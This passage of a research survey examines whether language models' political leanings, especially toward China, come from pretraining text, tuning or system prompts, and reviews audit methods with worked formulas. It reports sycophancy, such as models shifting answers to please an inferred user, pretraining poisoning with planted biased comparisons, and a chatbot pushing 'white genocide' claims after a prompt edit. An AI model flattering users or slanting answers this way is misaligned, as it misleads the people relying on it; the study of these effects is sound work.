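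When the researchers translated the tuning examples into Chinese, the effect was weaker for all three sets of text. This is an important qualification because a company that wants its chatbot to work well in Chinese is likely to tune it in Chinese as well. Tuning can also introduce its own bias.

Other experiments suggest that tuning does not fully erase what a model learned in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI systems misbehaved in 9% of tests, compared with 34% for a model without that text, after both received the same tuning. However, a model pretrained on extra text about badly behaved AI also misbehaved less often than the 34% model after tuning, so a slant in pretraining text does not always shift the tuned model's behavior in the expected direction. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that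 biased comparisons planted in pretraining text still affected answers after tuning.

The scoring adds some uncertainty because GPT-4o may have its own leanings about China. But it judged all three sets, so a constant leaning is unlikely to explain the differences between them. The 144 questions also have limited variety, because they come from a small group of templates, such as "Is this person a dictator?", with different leaders or institutions filled in. The study's margins of error account for the choice of questions but not for chance differences between training runs of the same model.

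### Changing the mix of languages

Newer experiments account for those chance differences. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 small models from scratch, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, including Chinese. They then examined where 1,000 English concepts, some of them about government and law, fell between pairs of opposites such as "individual" and "collective". For each comparison they calculated:

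Δ = difference between an English-only and a bilingual model − average difference between two English-only models

The English-only models in the last term differed only in their random starting point, so a positive Δ means that the second language changed the model more than chance normally does. Δ was positive in all 32 comparisons, although some estimates were imprecise. The result held when both models were trained on the same amount of English and when they were trained for the same total time. Different second languages could move the same concept in opposite directions, so the extra text did more than add noise.

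Chinese text can therefore change how a model represents ideas in English, which makes the English shift in the Llama 2 experiment more plausible. But Mukherjee and colleagues measured the models' internal representations, not their answers. A model may represent a concept as closer to "collective" and still give the same answers about China.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) addresses the complaint that English crowds out other languages. In models with 3 billion weights, raising the English share to as much as 60% did not harm performance in other languages, provided that the amount of text in those languages stayed the same. A model's ability in Chinese may therefore depend more on the amount of Chinese text than on its share of the training data. The experiment measured only text prediction and benchmark scores, so it does not show whether the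 same is true of political stance.

Adding or removing particular documents has less predictable results. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a fact generally helped a model learn it and removing them generally hindered it. But the model failed to learn some facts despite the additions and learned others despite the removals. If political claims behave similarly, deleting every state script from the training text might still leave some of the scripts' claims in the model's answers.

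None of these newer experiments varied the amount of Chinese state media in the training text and then asked the model political questions. A closer test of the effect on commercial models would mix the scripts into ordinary text throughout pretraining, at about the rate found on the web, and then tune the model in both languages. Cost may be less of an obstacle than it was for Waight and colleagues, because *Train Once, Answer All* describes a way to test many changes to the training text in a single run.

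## Comparing models before and after tuning

A rival explanation is that a model's political lean comes mainly from post-training. One way to test this is to put the same questions to a base model and its developer's tuned version of it. The two share the same pretraining, so a difference in their answers should come from tuning. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) made this comparison for disputes between countries and concluded that the lean originates in tuning, not pretraining.

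### Seven pairs of models

Bladon and Bent used seven families of models that anyone can download, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Three come from Western developers: Mistral from France, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4 from the United States. The other four are Chinese.

Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second country's airspace, and the second shoots it down, killing the crew. The first country blames a navigation error, while the second calls the incursion deliberate. Other scenarios involve border clashes, cyber attacks, trade pressure and disputed territory. Bladon and Bent filled the blanks with all 28 possible pairs of eight countries and translated everything into French and Chinese. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably by answering A or B.

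Models sometimes favour an option because of its position, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also reversed the question, asking which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should name China in answer to the original question and the other country in answer to the reversed one. If it names the same country both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. Only 31 scenarios passed this coherence test, which required the two answers to name different countries in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. Lowering the threshold to 50% raised the number of scenarios to 75 and did not change the direction of the results.

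The score is in *log-odds*:

log-odds = ln [p(China) / p(other country)]

A score of zero means the model is equally likely to choose either country, and each additional point multiplies the odds of it choosing China by about 2.7. Before tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 in English, or odds of about 0.86 to 1, which is not distinguishable from neutral. After tuning, it scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Tuning therefore multiplied the odds by about 21.

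| Chinese model | Developer | Before tuning | After tuning | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | 21 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | 3.9 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.5 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.8 |

After tuning, all three Western model families moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04 points. Six of the seven families moved toward their developer's side, with Yi the exception.

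Qwen's lean does not depend on facts about real countries. When Bladon and Bent used invented names, the tuned model most favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and least favoured "Bretherland", which sounds English. Telling the model to answer as neutrally as possible lowered its score on the "more justifiably" question from +3.09 to +1.37, but did not remove the lean.

### Doubts about the result

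The six-to-one split among the families is not strong evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight if each family were equally likely to move either way (p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but Qwen's shift is by far the largest.

GLM is a further problem. Its base model already had strong preferences among countries, and tuning reduced them, the opposite of what happened in every other family. Bladon and Bent suspect that this base model had already learned from instruction data. They exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral but still include GLM in the count of six. Without GLM, the count would be five of six, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

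The "developer's side" also refers only to whether a model moved toward or away from China. Tuning moved Mistral away from China, but the tuned model did not favour France in English, where it scored −1.46. In French it scored +0.45, which Bladon and Bent present as their clearest case of language changing a tuned model's preference. However, Mistral seldom answered in the required form. In English, the tuned version assigned only 9% of its probability to the letters A and B, and the base version assigned 0.04%.

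For most families, tuning may have strengthened an existing lean. All the base models except GLM scored slightly below zero on China, between −0.73 and −0.15. The tuned Western models and Yi ended up further below zero. Only Qwen and Baichuan changed sign, and Baichuan's final score can't be distinguished from neutral. The argument that tuning can create a lean from nothing therefore depends mainly on Qwen.

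Even Qwen's lean toward China was much less visible when the model could write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing. Its final choices then favoured China about as often as the other country, because it tended to pick B whether China was option A or B. The probabilities behind those choices still favoured China, but by about 2.3 to 1 instead of 18 to 1.

The results on language are also mixed. Switching from English to Chinese made five of the seven tuned models more favourable to China and two less so, a split that could easily happen by chance (p = 0.45). The effect of switching was not reliably larger in tuned models than in base models (p = 0.66).

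The base models were more consistent, with all seven more favourable to China in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81 points. Bladon and Bent do not test this pattern, and it includes the unreliable Mistral and GLM base models. Still, one would expect a small language gap before tuning if Chinese training text were the cause. Another possible explanation is that Claude produced the translations in the style of Xinhua, which may itself have prompted more favourable answers.

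### How tuning can carry values

Tuning usually begins by training the model to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular sets of examples and tracked the models' answers to 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. One set, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. The other, Alpaca, contains artificial tasks, and 67% of its relevant examples supported the position in question.

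The models adopted the slant of the examples they were trained on. On immigration, training a small Llama model on the WildChat dataset raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged but raised the supportive share by 15 points. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they can change the political slant of a model's answers without intending to.

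Human ratings usually come next. People compare two answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, so that:

p(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The developer then tunes the chatbot to produce answers with high scores while staying close to its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this process. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where β sets how strongly the reward counts. For two answers A and B, this means:

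log-odds after tuning = log-odds before tuning + β (r_A − r_B)

A small but consistent preference among raters adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and a larger β increases that amount. The starting log-odds remain in the sum, so a bias from pretraining persists unless the reward cancels it.

Raters can pass on a preference only if they see answers that differ in the relevant way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows this mathematically for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The reward model can learn to favour agreement only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. By the same logic, even very partisan raters would teach the model little about politics if both answers in every pair took the same political position.

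This may be why Bhatia and colleagues found that two standard sets of ratings, in which the paired answers differed mostly in style, barely changed the models' stances. They then trained models on 9,453 pairs with one answer for a position and one against. *Direct preference optimization*, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 53 percentage points when support was the preferred answer. An older method, which penalises any departure from the starting model, had almost no effect on the same pairs.

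The choice of raters may also matter. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which tuned models leaned further left than base models. Santurkar's group suspected this was because the people who produce tuning data tend to be young, well educated and liberal.

### The politics of reward models

Partisan raters, however, cannot be the whole explanation. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements about American politics. Three publicly available reward models all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers then trained their own reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing political content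 from the training data. These models also favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases, and the larger models usually favoured them more strongly.

The lean was strong on climate and labour unions but reversed on taxes. Fulay and colleagues checked whether a writing style shared by false and right-leaning statements could explain the results, but it did not explain most of them. They suggest that the models may have learned in pretraining which subjects are politically charged.

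Christian and colleagues provide firmer evidence that pretraining influences reward models, which developers normally build from existing language models. They compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same ratings, one built on Llama and the other on Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", while the Gemma-based model scored "Love" higher.

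The researchers traced this difference to the base models, then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical ratings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that was not enough for reward models built on Qwen. The study concerns general values, not views on China, but it shows that a bias introduced during tuning can originate in pretraining.

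### Tuning a model toward a chosen position

Several researchers have deliberately given models a political position. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) describes tuning identical models toward American conservative or liberal answers and reports that two to three dozen examples can be enough to shift them.

Weeber and colleagues tested whether such a shift carries over to other languages. They used statements from English-language party manifestos to make two sets of 20,000 examples, one in which the left-wing response was preferred and one in which the right-wing response was. They tuned Llama 3.1 8b and a smaller Microsoft model, Phi 3.5, on each set. The models then responded to 239 statements from European voting guides in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

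Tuning in English moved the answers in all five languages by nearly the same amount. Tuning to the right moved them further than tuning to the left, probably because the models already leaned left. The shift also appeared when the models wrote short opinion pieces, although even the right-tuned versions mostly remained left of centre.

If tuning shifts a model's answers in every language together, it cannot easily explain why those answers differ between Chinese and English. Uneven training text would be a more natural cause. But this experiment covered only five Western languages, all with plenty of training text, and Weeber and colleagues warn that Chinese might behave differently. Developers can also tune separately in Chinese, and Chinese law gives domestic developers a reason to do so on political subjects.

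### What developers aim for

Developers also use written guidelines. In one method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and its judgments replace some of the human ratings. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *Position* that revising such a list takes less work than collecting new ratings and retraining a reward model.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. In a later update on elections, the company traces this principle to Claude's constitution, its written statement of how the model should behave, and explains that it rewards answers that reflect chosen traits. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* quotes one such trait, which mentions respect for "the importance of traditional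 values and institutions". The outlet argues that Anthropic is adapting Claude to current political demands in the United States.

Anthropic was under political pressure. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy for ideological agendas (Fortune, 2025). The White House's AI adviser also publicly accused Anthropic of promoting liberal ideology. However, Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, before the order.

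Anthropic's automated test checks how well a model presents and engages with opposing views and how often it refuses to answer. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, about 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These models are now old, but the spread suggests that developers' choices matter. Because the test covers only finished models, the scores can't be used to separate the effects of tuning from those of pretraining.

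A developer can also change a chatbot's politics without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the chatbot receives before a conversation. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. Ball and Hackemann cite this as a case of deliberate realignment to promote Musk's agenda. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. System prompts are therefore a third possible source of political lean, besides pretraining and tuning. Researchers who run a downloaded model can leave out the system prompt, but those who test a public chatbot usually cannot.

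### Why the two accounts disagree

The evidence that bias comes from training text and the evidence that it comes from tuning conflict less than they seem to, because each study could detect only the cause it varied. Waight and colleagues changed the pretraining text and kept the tuning the same, while Bladon and Bent compared models with the same pretraining but different tuning. Neither study measured the relative size of the two effects.

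The two studies also asked about different things. Waight and colleagues asked about a country's own leaders and institutions, while Bladon and Bent asked who was right in an invented dispute, which state news could not have covered. Bladon and Bent also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where they expect Chinese developers' preferences to be strongest. A base model could be neutral about an imaginary airspace incident and still have learned from state news that China is a "people's democracy".

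The answer format matters too, because base models often handle forced choices badly. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that the base version of OLMo, an open American model, answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions, so its answers can't be used to judge its politics. Bladon and Bent's base models mostly did divide their probability between A and B, but a model could still score near zero because it had not connected the question with what it had learned. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out a hidden lean of this kind.

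Open-ended text can reveal a model's political lean. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences, most of them about American politics. The base model completed them with partisan opinions, though not always from the same side. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be "a disaster". The tuned model described the subject or listed arguments from both sides.

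Tam then examined the models' hidden states, using a direction that separates Republican from Democratic politicians' tweets. The base model's scores along this direction had more than four times the range of the tuned model's. When Tam pushed the hidden states toward partisan content, the base model's text became partisan, while the tuned model's text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but largely disconnected it from the output. The evidence comes from one model, and Tam had located the direction in the tuned version, so the base model's scores are harder to interpret.

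Tuning made Llama look more neutral in Tam's study but made most of Bladon and Bent's models look less neutral. The question format probably explains much of this difference. A tuned model that can write freely often declines to take a side. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), tuning raised the share of neutral responses from 3.1% to 22.1% for a Gemma model, from 0% to 11.4% for a Llama model and from 5.1% to 16.2% for a Qwen model. A question that allows only A or B doesn't let the model decline, so it may reveal a preference that users would rarely see.

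Tuned models also give more uniform answers. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared how well base and tuned models predicted different groups' judgments of a text. The tuned models' errors varied much less but leaned more consistently in one direction. Similarly, a base model may contain conflicting views of China that roughly cancel out on average, while tuning may make one of them dominant. In that case, tuning would select among views the model learned in pretraining.

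The most direct evidence on both stages concerns politics in English. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the text used at each stage of training OLMo 3. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in the pretraining text and by 6.3 to 1 in the example answers used for tuning. The base model already leaned the same way as the tuned versions on eight policy issues, though less strongly. Its positions also correlated closely with those in its pretraining text, at about 0.9.

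This suggests that tuning strengthened an existing lean. That explanation fits the Western model families in Bladon and Bent's study better than it fits Qwen. But the correlation cannot show which stage matters more, because the text at every stage leaned the same way.

The models in Waight and colleagues' training experiment were about as small as Bladon and Bent's. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that political lean increases with model size, so the figures from both studies may not hold for a current chatbot.

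### An experiment that could decide

A suitable design already exists for other kinds of bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two base models, each on its own set of example answers and, separately, on the other's. They repeated the tuning with three random starting points to allow for chance. The resulting models answered questions testing 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data.

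Studies of sycophancy found the opposite. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared models that developers had tuned in different ways from the same base. The tuned models gave in to users on different questions, and the base model was the worst predictor of which ones. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested OLMo 2 after each stage of training. On questions the model could otherwise answer correctly, misleading cues changed 5.3% of the base model's answers and 57.7% after the first stage of tuning. The relative influence of pretraining and tuning therefore depends on the behaviour, and these results don't show what it is for politics.

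A political version would start with two base models that differ only in whether their pretraining text includes Chinese state news. Researchers would tune one copy of each model on examples from a Chinese developer and another on examples from a Western developer, saving a version after every stage. They would then ask each version about disputes between states and about China's own institutions, in Chinese and English, using forced-choice and open-ended questions. If pretraining text matters most, the two base models should still differ after the same tuning, especially in Chinese. If tuning matters most, models with the same tuning should give similar answers regardless of their pretraining text. The state news might also affect answers under only one kind of tuning, which would mean that tuning can bring out or suppress what a model learned earlier.

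Pretraining two large models is expensive, and developers rarely release their tuning data. Researchers could test the most important case more cheaply by taking the Qwen 2.5 base model, which anyone can download, and tuning it on public examples written outside China. If the tuned model stayed near neutral on Bladon and Bent's scenarios, Alibaba's own tuning would be the likely source of the 18-to-1 lean. If it moved strongly toward China, the lean must have already been in the base model, and the forced-choice test failed to detect it.

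## Measuring bias across languages

An audit tests a finished model by asking it the same questions under different conditions and comparing the answers. Auditors don't need access to the training text or the weights, so they can test commercial chatbots, which researchers can't study through training experiments. However, flawed questions, translations or scoring can produce differences that have little to do with politics.

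### Questions and translation

Auditors first have to choose their questions. Waight and colleagues wrote questions about leaders, institutions and political systems, where they expected state media to have the most influence. These questions test their theory well but may not resemble what people usually ask, so they also ran the audit on real users' questions. Lim and Röttger (2026) instead took 60 issues from American news about China and Chinese news about the United States for *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. This method relies less on the researchers' judgment but favours subjects on which the two countries disagree.

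The questions must mean the same thing in every language. International surveys offer ready-made translations. *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft by Han and Liu, used 260 questions from the World Values Survey in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The sets still differed, because the survey had left some sensitive questions out of its mainland version. A fair comparison should use only the questions available in all the languages.

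Auditors who write their own questions can check a translation by having another program translate it back. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,770 short phrases in 15 languages. A separate model graded how well each one matched the English and gave 88.9% of them the top grade. Most of the doubtful phrases were single words such as "supporting" or "opposing", which often came back as a synonym, so requiring an exact match is too strict.

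A translation can be accurate and still take a political side, as when a translator renders "Taiwan's president" with the mainland phrase for "leader of the Taiwan region". In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such choices within English, for example by replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" in the same policy question. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2% for models available only through their developers.

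### Answer formats

Auditors use four main formats, which can overlap. The political compass, for example, is a questionnaire that also forces a choice.

| Format | The model's task | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Pick one of a few options, none of them neutral | Easy to score, and can expose a preference that a free answer would hide | The model may take a side only because it has to |
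| Questionnaire | Rate survey statements on a scale | Allows comparison with human respondents | The order and labels of the options can change the answer |
| Open answer | Reply in its own words | Close to how people question chatbots | Someone has to judge the stance |
| Writing task | Write a letter, report or story about an issue | Matches a common use of chatbots | Someone has to judge the stance, and the genre may affect it |

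The order of the options can greatly affect a model's answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale and found that the average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the model was small, which may have made the effect larger. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports order effects in every model it tested on opinion questions with four options. A simple remedy is to reverse the order for half the answers.

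### Why forced-choice tests proved unstable

Many early audits used the Political Compass test, which offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that gave the test to language models. Ten used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four answers.

Röttger's group then gave the quiz to ten models of the time without any such pressure. Five chose an option for at most one statement, and even the model that chose most often made no choice for about a quarter of them. Of 100 sampled replies without a valid choice, 63 gave arguments for both sides. Firmer instructions, including a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job, made some models choose and others stop choosing.

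Small changes in wording also moved the scores. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of each statement instead of asking how it "perceived" the statement, the economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and the social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift is larger than the gap the quiz's makers put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

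The answers changed again when the models had to write something, such as a blog post, that took a clear position. GPT-3.5 disagreed in writing with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice version, and an early Mistral model did so with 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. This suggests that some of the multiple-choice "opinions" came from a tendency to agree with whatever statement the model was given.

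Newer models answer more consistently when the statements are reworded, but the problem remains. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave the quiz to five models in English, Spanish and French. The correlation between answers to the original and reworded English statements was 0.81 for GPT-3.5 and 0.95 for GPT-5.2 (the maximum is 1). Four of the five models still scored 0.9 to 2.5 points higher on the economic scale with the reworded English version, although the researchers collected the two sets of answers at different times.

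These shifts are as large as many of the differences between languages. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right on economics in Spanish than in English, but this gap disappeared with the reworded version. A second political quiz also showed differences between languages, but not always for the same models or in the same direction. Changing the language from English to Spanish or French also reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, although some pairs had scored almost the same in English.

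*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz as practical for very large comparisons, since collecting millions of open answers would take too much computing. It also cites a 2024 study by Rozado, who found that models lean the same way on several different tests. This defence is fair for a question as broad as whether most models lean left. Levy Yeyati's group, for example, found all five models left of centre on economics in all three languages. The defence is weaker for differences between languages, because a change of wording can remove or reverse them.

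It is also unclear whether the quiz detects real changes in a model. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) ran it about 3,000 times on models tuned with eight different datasets and found that the type of dataset had no significant effect. Either the tuning hardly changed the models' politics or the quiz failed to detect the change.

Open formats reduce these problems but don't remove them. GPT-3.5 still contradicted itself on 13 statements when it wrote freely, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that slanted assumptions in a question affected free text particularly strongly. Researchers also disagree about how forced choice affects answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which forced answers were close to random after correction for option order and labels, another in which cultural differences grew stronger once models could answer freely, and a third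 in which the format made little difference.

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on tasks that resemble real use, trying many wordings, and limiting conclusions to the setting tested. *Whose Side Are You On?* follows much of this advice. For each politician's post, the model answers five direct questions about its stance and writes a reply and a comment.

### Wordings and repeats

Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the answer hardly varies. Repeating a question measures this randomness but doesn't show how the model would respond to a different wording. If an audit puts a question in W wordings and asks each one R times, the uncertainty of the average answer is:

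variance of the average = (variance between wordings) / W + (variance between repeats) / (W × R)

Suppose the variance is 4 between wordings and 1 between repeats of the same wording. Asking one wording 100 times gives an average answer with a variance of 4 + 0.01 = 4.01, while asking ten wordings once each gives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The second audit is far more precise with a tenth of the questions. Han and Liu asked each question 300 times in each language, so they learned a lot about chance variation but little about the effect of wording.

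Prompt wording appears to be the bigger problem in practice. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in their scores to differences among prompts on the same topic in the same language, and they found almost the same spread after setting the temperature to zero.

### Hiding the language from the judge

Raters who see one answer in Chinese and another in English may score them according to what they expect from each language. Waight and colleagues prevented this by translating the answers. For each question, they paired the original English answer with an English translation of the Chinese one, and the original Chinese answer with a Chinese translation of the English one. Each research assistant saw one of the two pairs, chosen at random. When a model was the judge, it rated both pairs, and the researchers averaged the results.

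One answer in each pair is always a translation, and a judge may prefer the original because it reads more naturally. Using both languages also helps cancel out this preference. Suppose the Chinese answer deserves to win 70% of the time, but original text has an advantage of five percentage points. The Chinese answer would then win 65% of the English pairs, where it is the translation, and 75% of the Chinese pairs, where it is the original. The average is still 70%, but this works only if the advantage is about equally strong in both languages.

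Even with this kind of blinding, a phrase such as "people's democracy" may reveal where an answer came from in any language. A translator can also soften or sharpen the tone.

### Checking and correcting model judges

People take a long time to read thousands of answers, so most large audits use a model as the judge. In Waight and colleagues' main audit, GPT-4o compared the answers of the GPT models, and Claude Opus compared those of the Claude models. Researchers need to check the model's judgments against human ones, preferably in each language separately, because a judge that is more lenient in Chinese would produce a language gap by itself.

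Lim and Röttger had people label 500 texts, half in each language, and compared six candidate judges with those labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 score of 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese. *F1* combines how often the judge is right when it uses a label with the share of texts deserving that label that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The near-equal scores are reassuring, but the judge's mistakes could still lean in different directions in each language.

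The direction of the mistakes matters more than their number. If a judge is wrong about 10% of pairs and always in favour of the Chinese answer, it raises the win rate by ten points. If its mistakes fall evenly on both sides, they cancel out. Waight and colleagues checked for this with *design-based supervised learning*, a method that uses human labels for a random sample of pairs to correct the result for all of them. In its simplest form:

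corrected rate = judge's rate on all pairs + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge picks the Chinese answer in 80% of all pairs. In the sample that people also labeled, the judge picks it in 81% of pairs and people pick it in 76%. The corrected rate is 80 + (76 − 81) = 75%. The full method also widens the margin of error to reflect the limited number of human labels. Waight and colleagues used the majority vote of three research assistants as the human label, and the correction changed their results very little.

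Another check is to use a different judge. In a separate test by Amayuelas's group, three judges from different developers varied in how many answer pairs they rated as even-handed, from 85.9% to 97.2%, but they agreed on which topics had the most lopsided answers. Comparisons between topics or languages are therefore probably more reliable than any single percentage.

### Working out a win rate

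The 75.3% from Waight and colleagues' human audit is a win rate over 70 questions about China. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a win rate p over n questions is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here the square root is √(0.753 × 0.247 / 70) = 0.052, and 1.96 times that is 0.101. The interval runs from about 65% to 85%, well above 50%. It is somewhat wider than necessary because the formula treats each question as a single win or loss, while each score was actually the share of nine assistants choosing the Chinese answer. Adding assistants would not narrow the interval much, since its width depends mainly on the number of questions. If many questions are variations on one template, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

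The researchers also asked 191 control questions that were not about China. The Chinese answer won 52.8% of these comparisons, with an interval of about 46% to 60%, which includes 50%. Its win rate was 22.5 percentage points higher on the questions about China, with an interval of roughly 10 to 35, so the preference for the Chinese answer was mostly specific to those questions.

### Working out a Jensen-Shannon divergence

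When a judge sorts answers into categories instead of comparing pairs, auditors need a way to compare two sets of percentages. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) measures how far each set is from their average. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i in the two languages, and mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2, then:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The result is 0 when the two sets are identical and ln 2, or about 0.693, when they have no category in common. The table applies the formula to the shares Lim and Röttger published for texts by DeepSeek-V3 on 30 issues about China.

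| Stance | English | Chinese | Average | Contribution to JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only pro | 10.9% | 30.2% | 20.6% | 0.0237 |
| Mostly pro | 5.2% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 0.0013 |
| Neutral | 49.4% | 43.4% | 46.4% | 0.0009 |
| Mostly con | 23.1% | 11.2% | 17.1% | 0.0105 |
| Only con | 11.0% | 3.6% | 7.3% | 0.0098 |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 0.0069 |

For "only pro", the calculation is ½ [0.109 × ln(0.109 / 0.206) + 0.302 × ln(0.302 / 0.206)], or about 0.024. The six contributions add up to 0.053 nats. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.077 bits, on a scale where the maximum is 1. Studies use both units, so it helps to check which one applies before comparing figures.

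A JSD of 0.053 looks small for such a visible change. JSD doesn't measure direction, so it would be the same if the two languages swapped places. The shares show that critical texts outnumbered favourable ones by 18 percentage points in English, while favourable texts led by 23 points in Chinese. JSD also ignores the order of the categories, so a move from "mostly pro" to "only pro" counts as much as an equally large move from "only con" to "only pro".

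Pooling all 30 issues can also hide differences, because a warmer tone on one issue may offset a colder tone on another. Small samples can exaggerate differences, because JSD can't be negative and any chance difference pushes it above zero. An auditor can estimate this effect by comparing two batches of answers in the same language.

### Other explanations for a difference

Loaded translation, among other things, can make a model's answers differ between languages even when its political leanings do not. A second, independent translation can test for this. When Levy Yeyati's group replaced the official Spanish and French versions of the political compass with machine translations, 12 of the 13 clearest differences between languages remained clear and kept their direction. Amayuelas and colleagues had only one translation per language, so they compared synonyms instead. Swapping synonyms within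 a language moved their score by 0.163 on average, while changing the language moved it by 0.284. Wording could therefore explain a good part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

The model may also write more warmly in one language about everything. Control questions on other subjects can show this, as in Waight and colleagues' audit. Lim and Röttger's results for DeepSeek-V3 allow a similar check. On issues about the United States, the share of "only pro" texts was 5 percentage points higher in Chinese than in English (11.1% against 6.1%), compared with 19.3 points higher on issues about China. The share of critical texts about American issues was 11 points higher in Chinese (30.2% against 19.2%), so the model was not simply warmer in Chinese. These issues are an imperfect control because some, such as American policy on Taiwan, also involve China.

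Control questions can't rule out that the model is adjusting its answers to an inferred user. A question in simplified Chinese suggests a user from mainland China, and a model that adjusts to such a user might praise only China. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) showed how strong this adjustment can be in English. Without any information about the user, six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70% to 77% of the most partisan survey questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14% and 43%.

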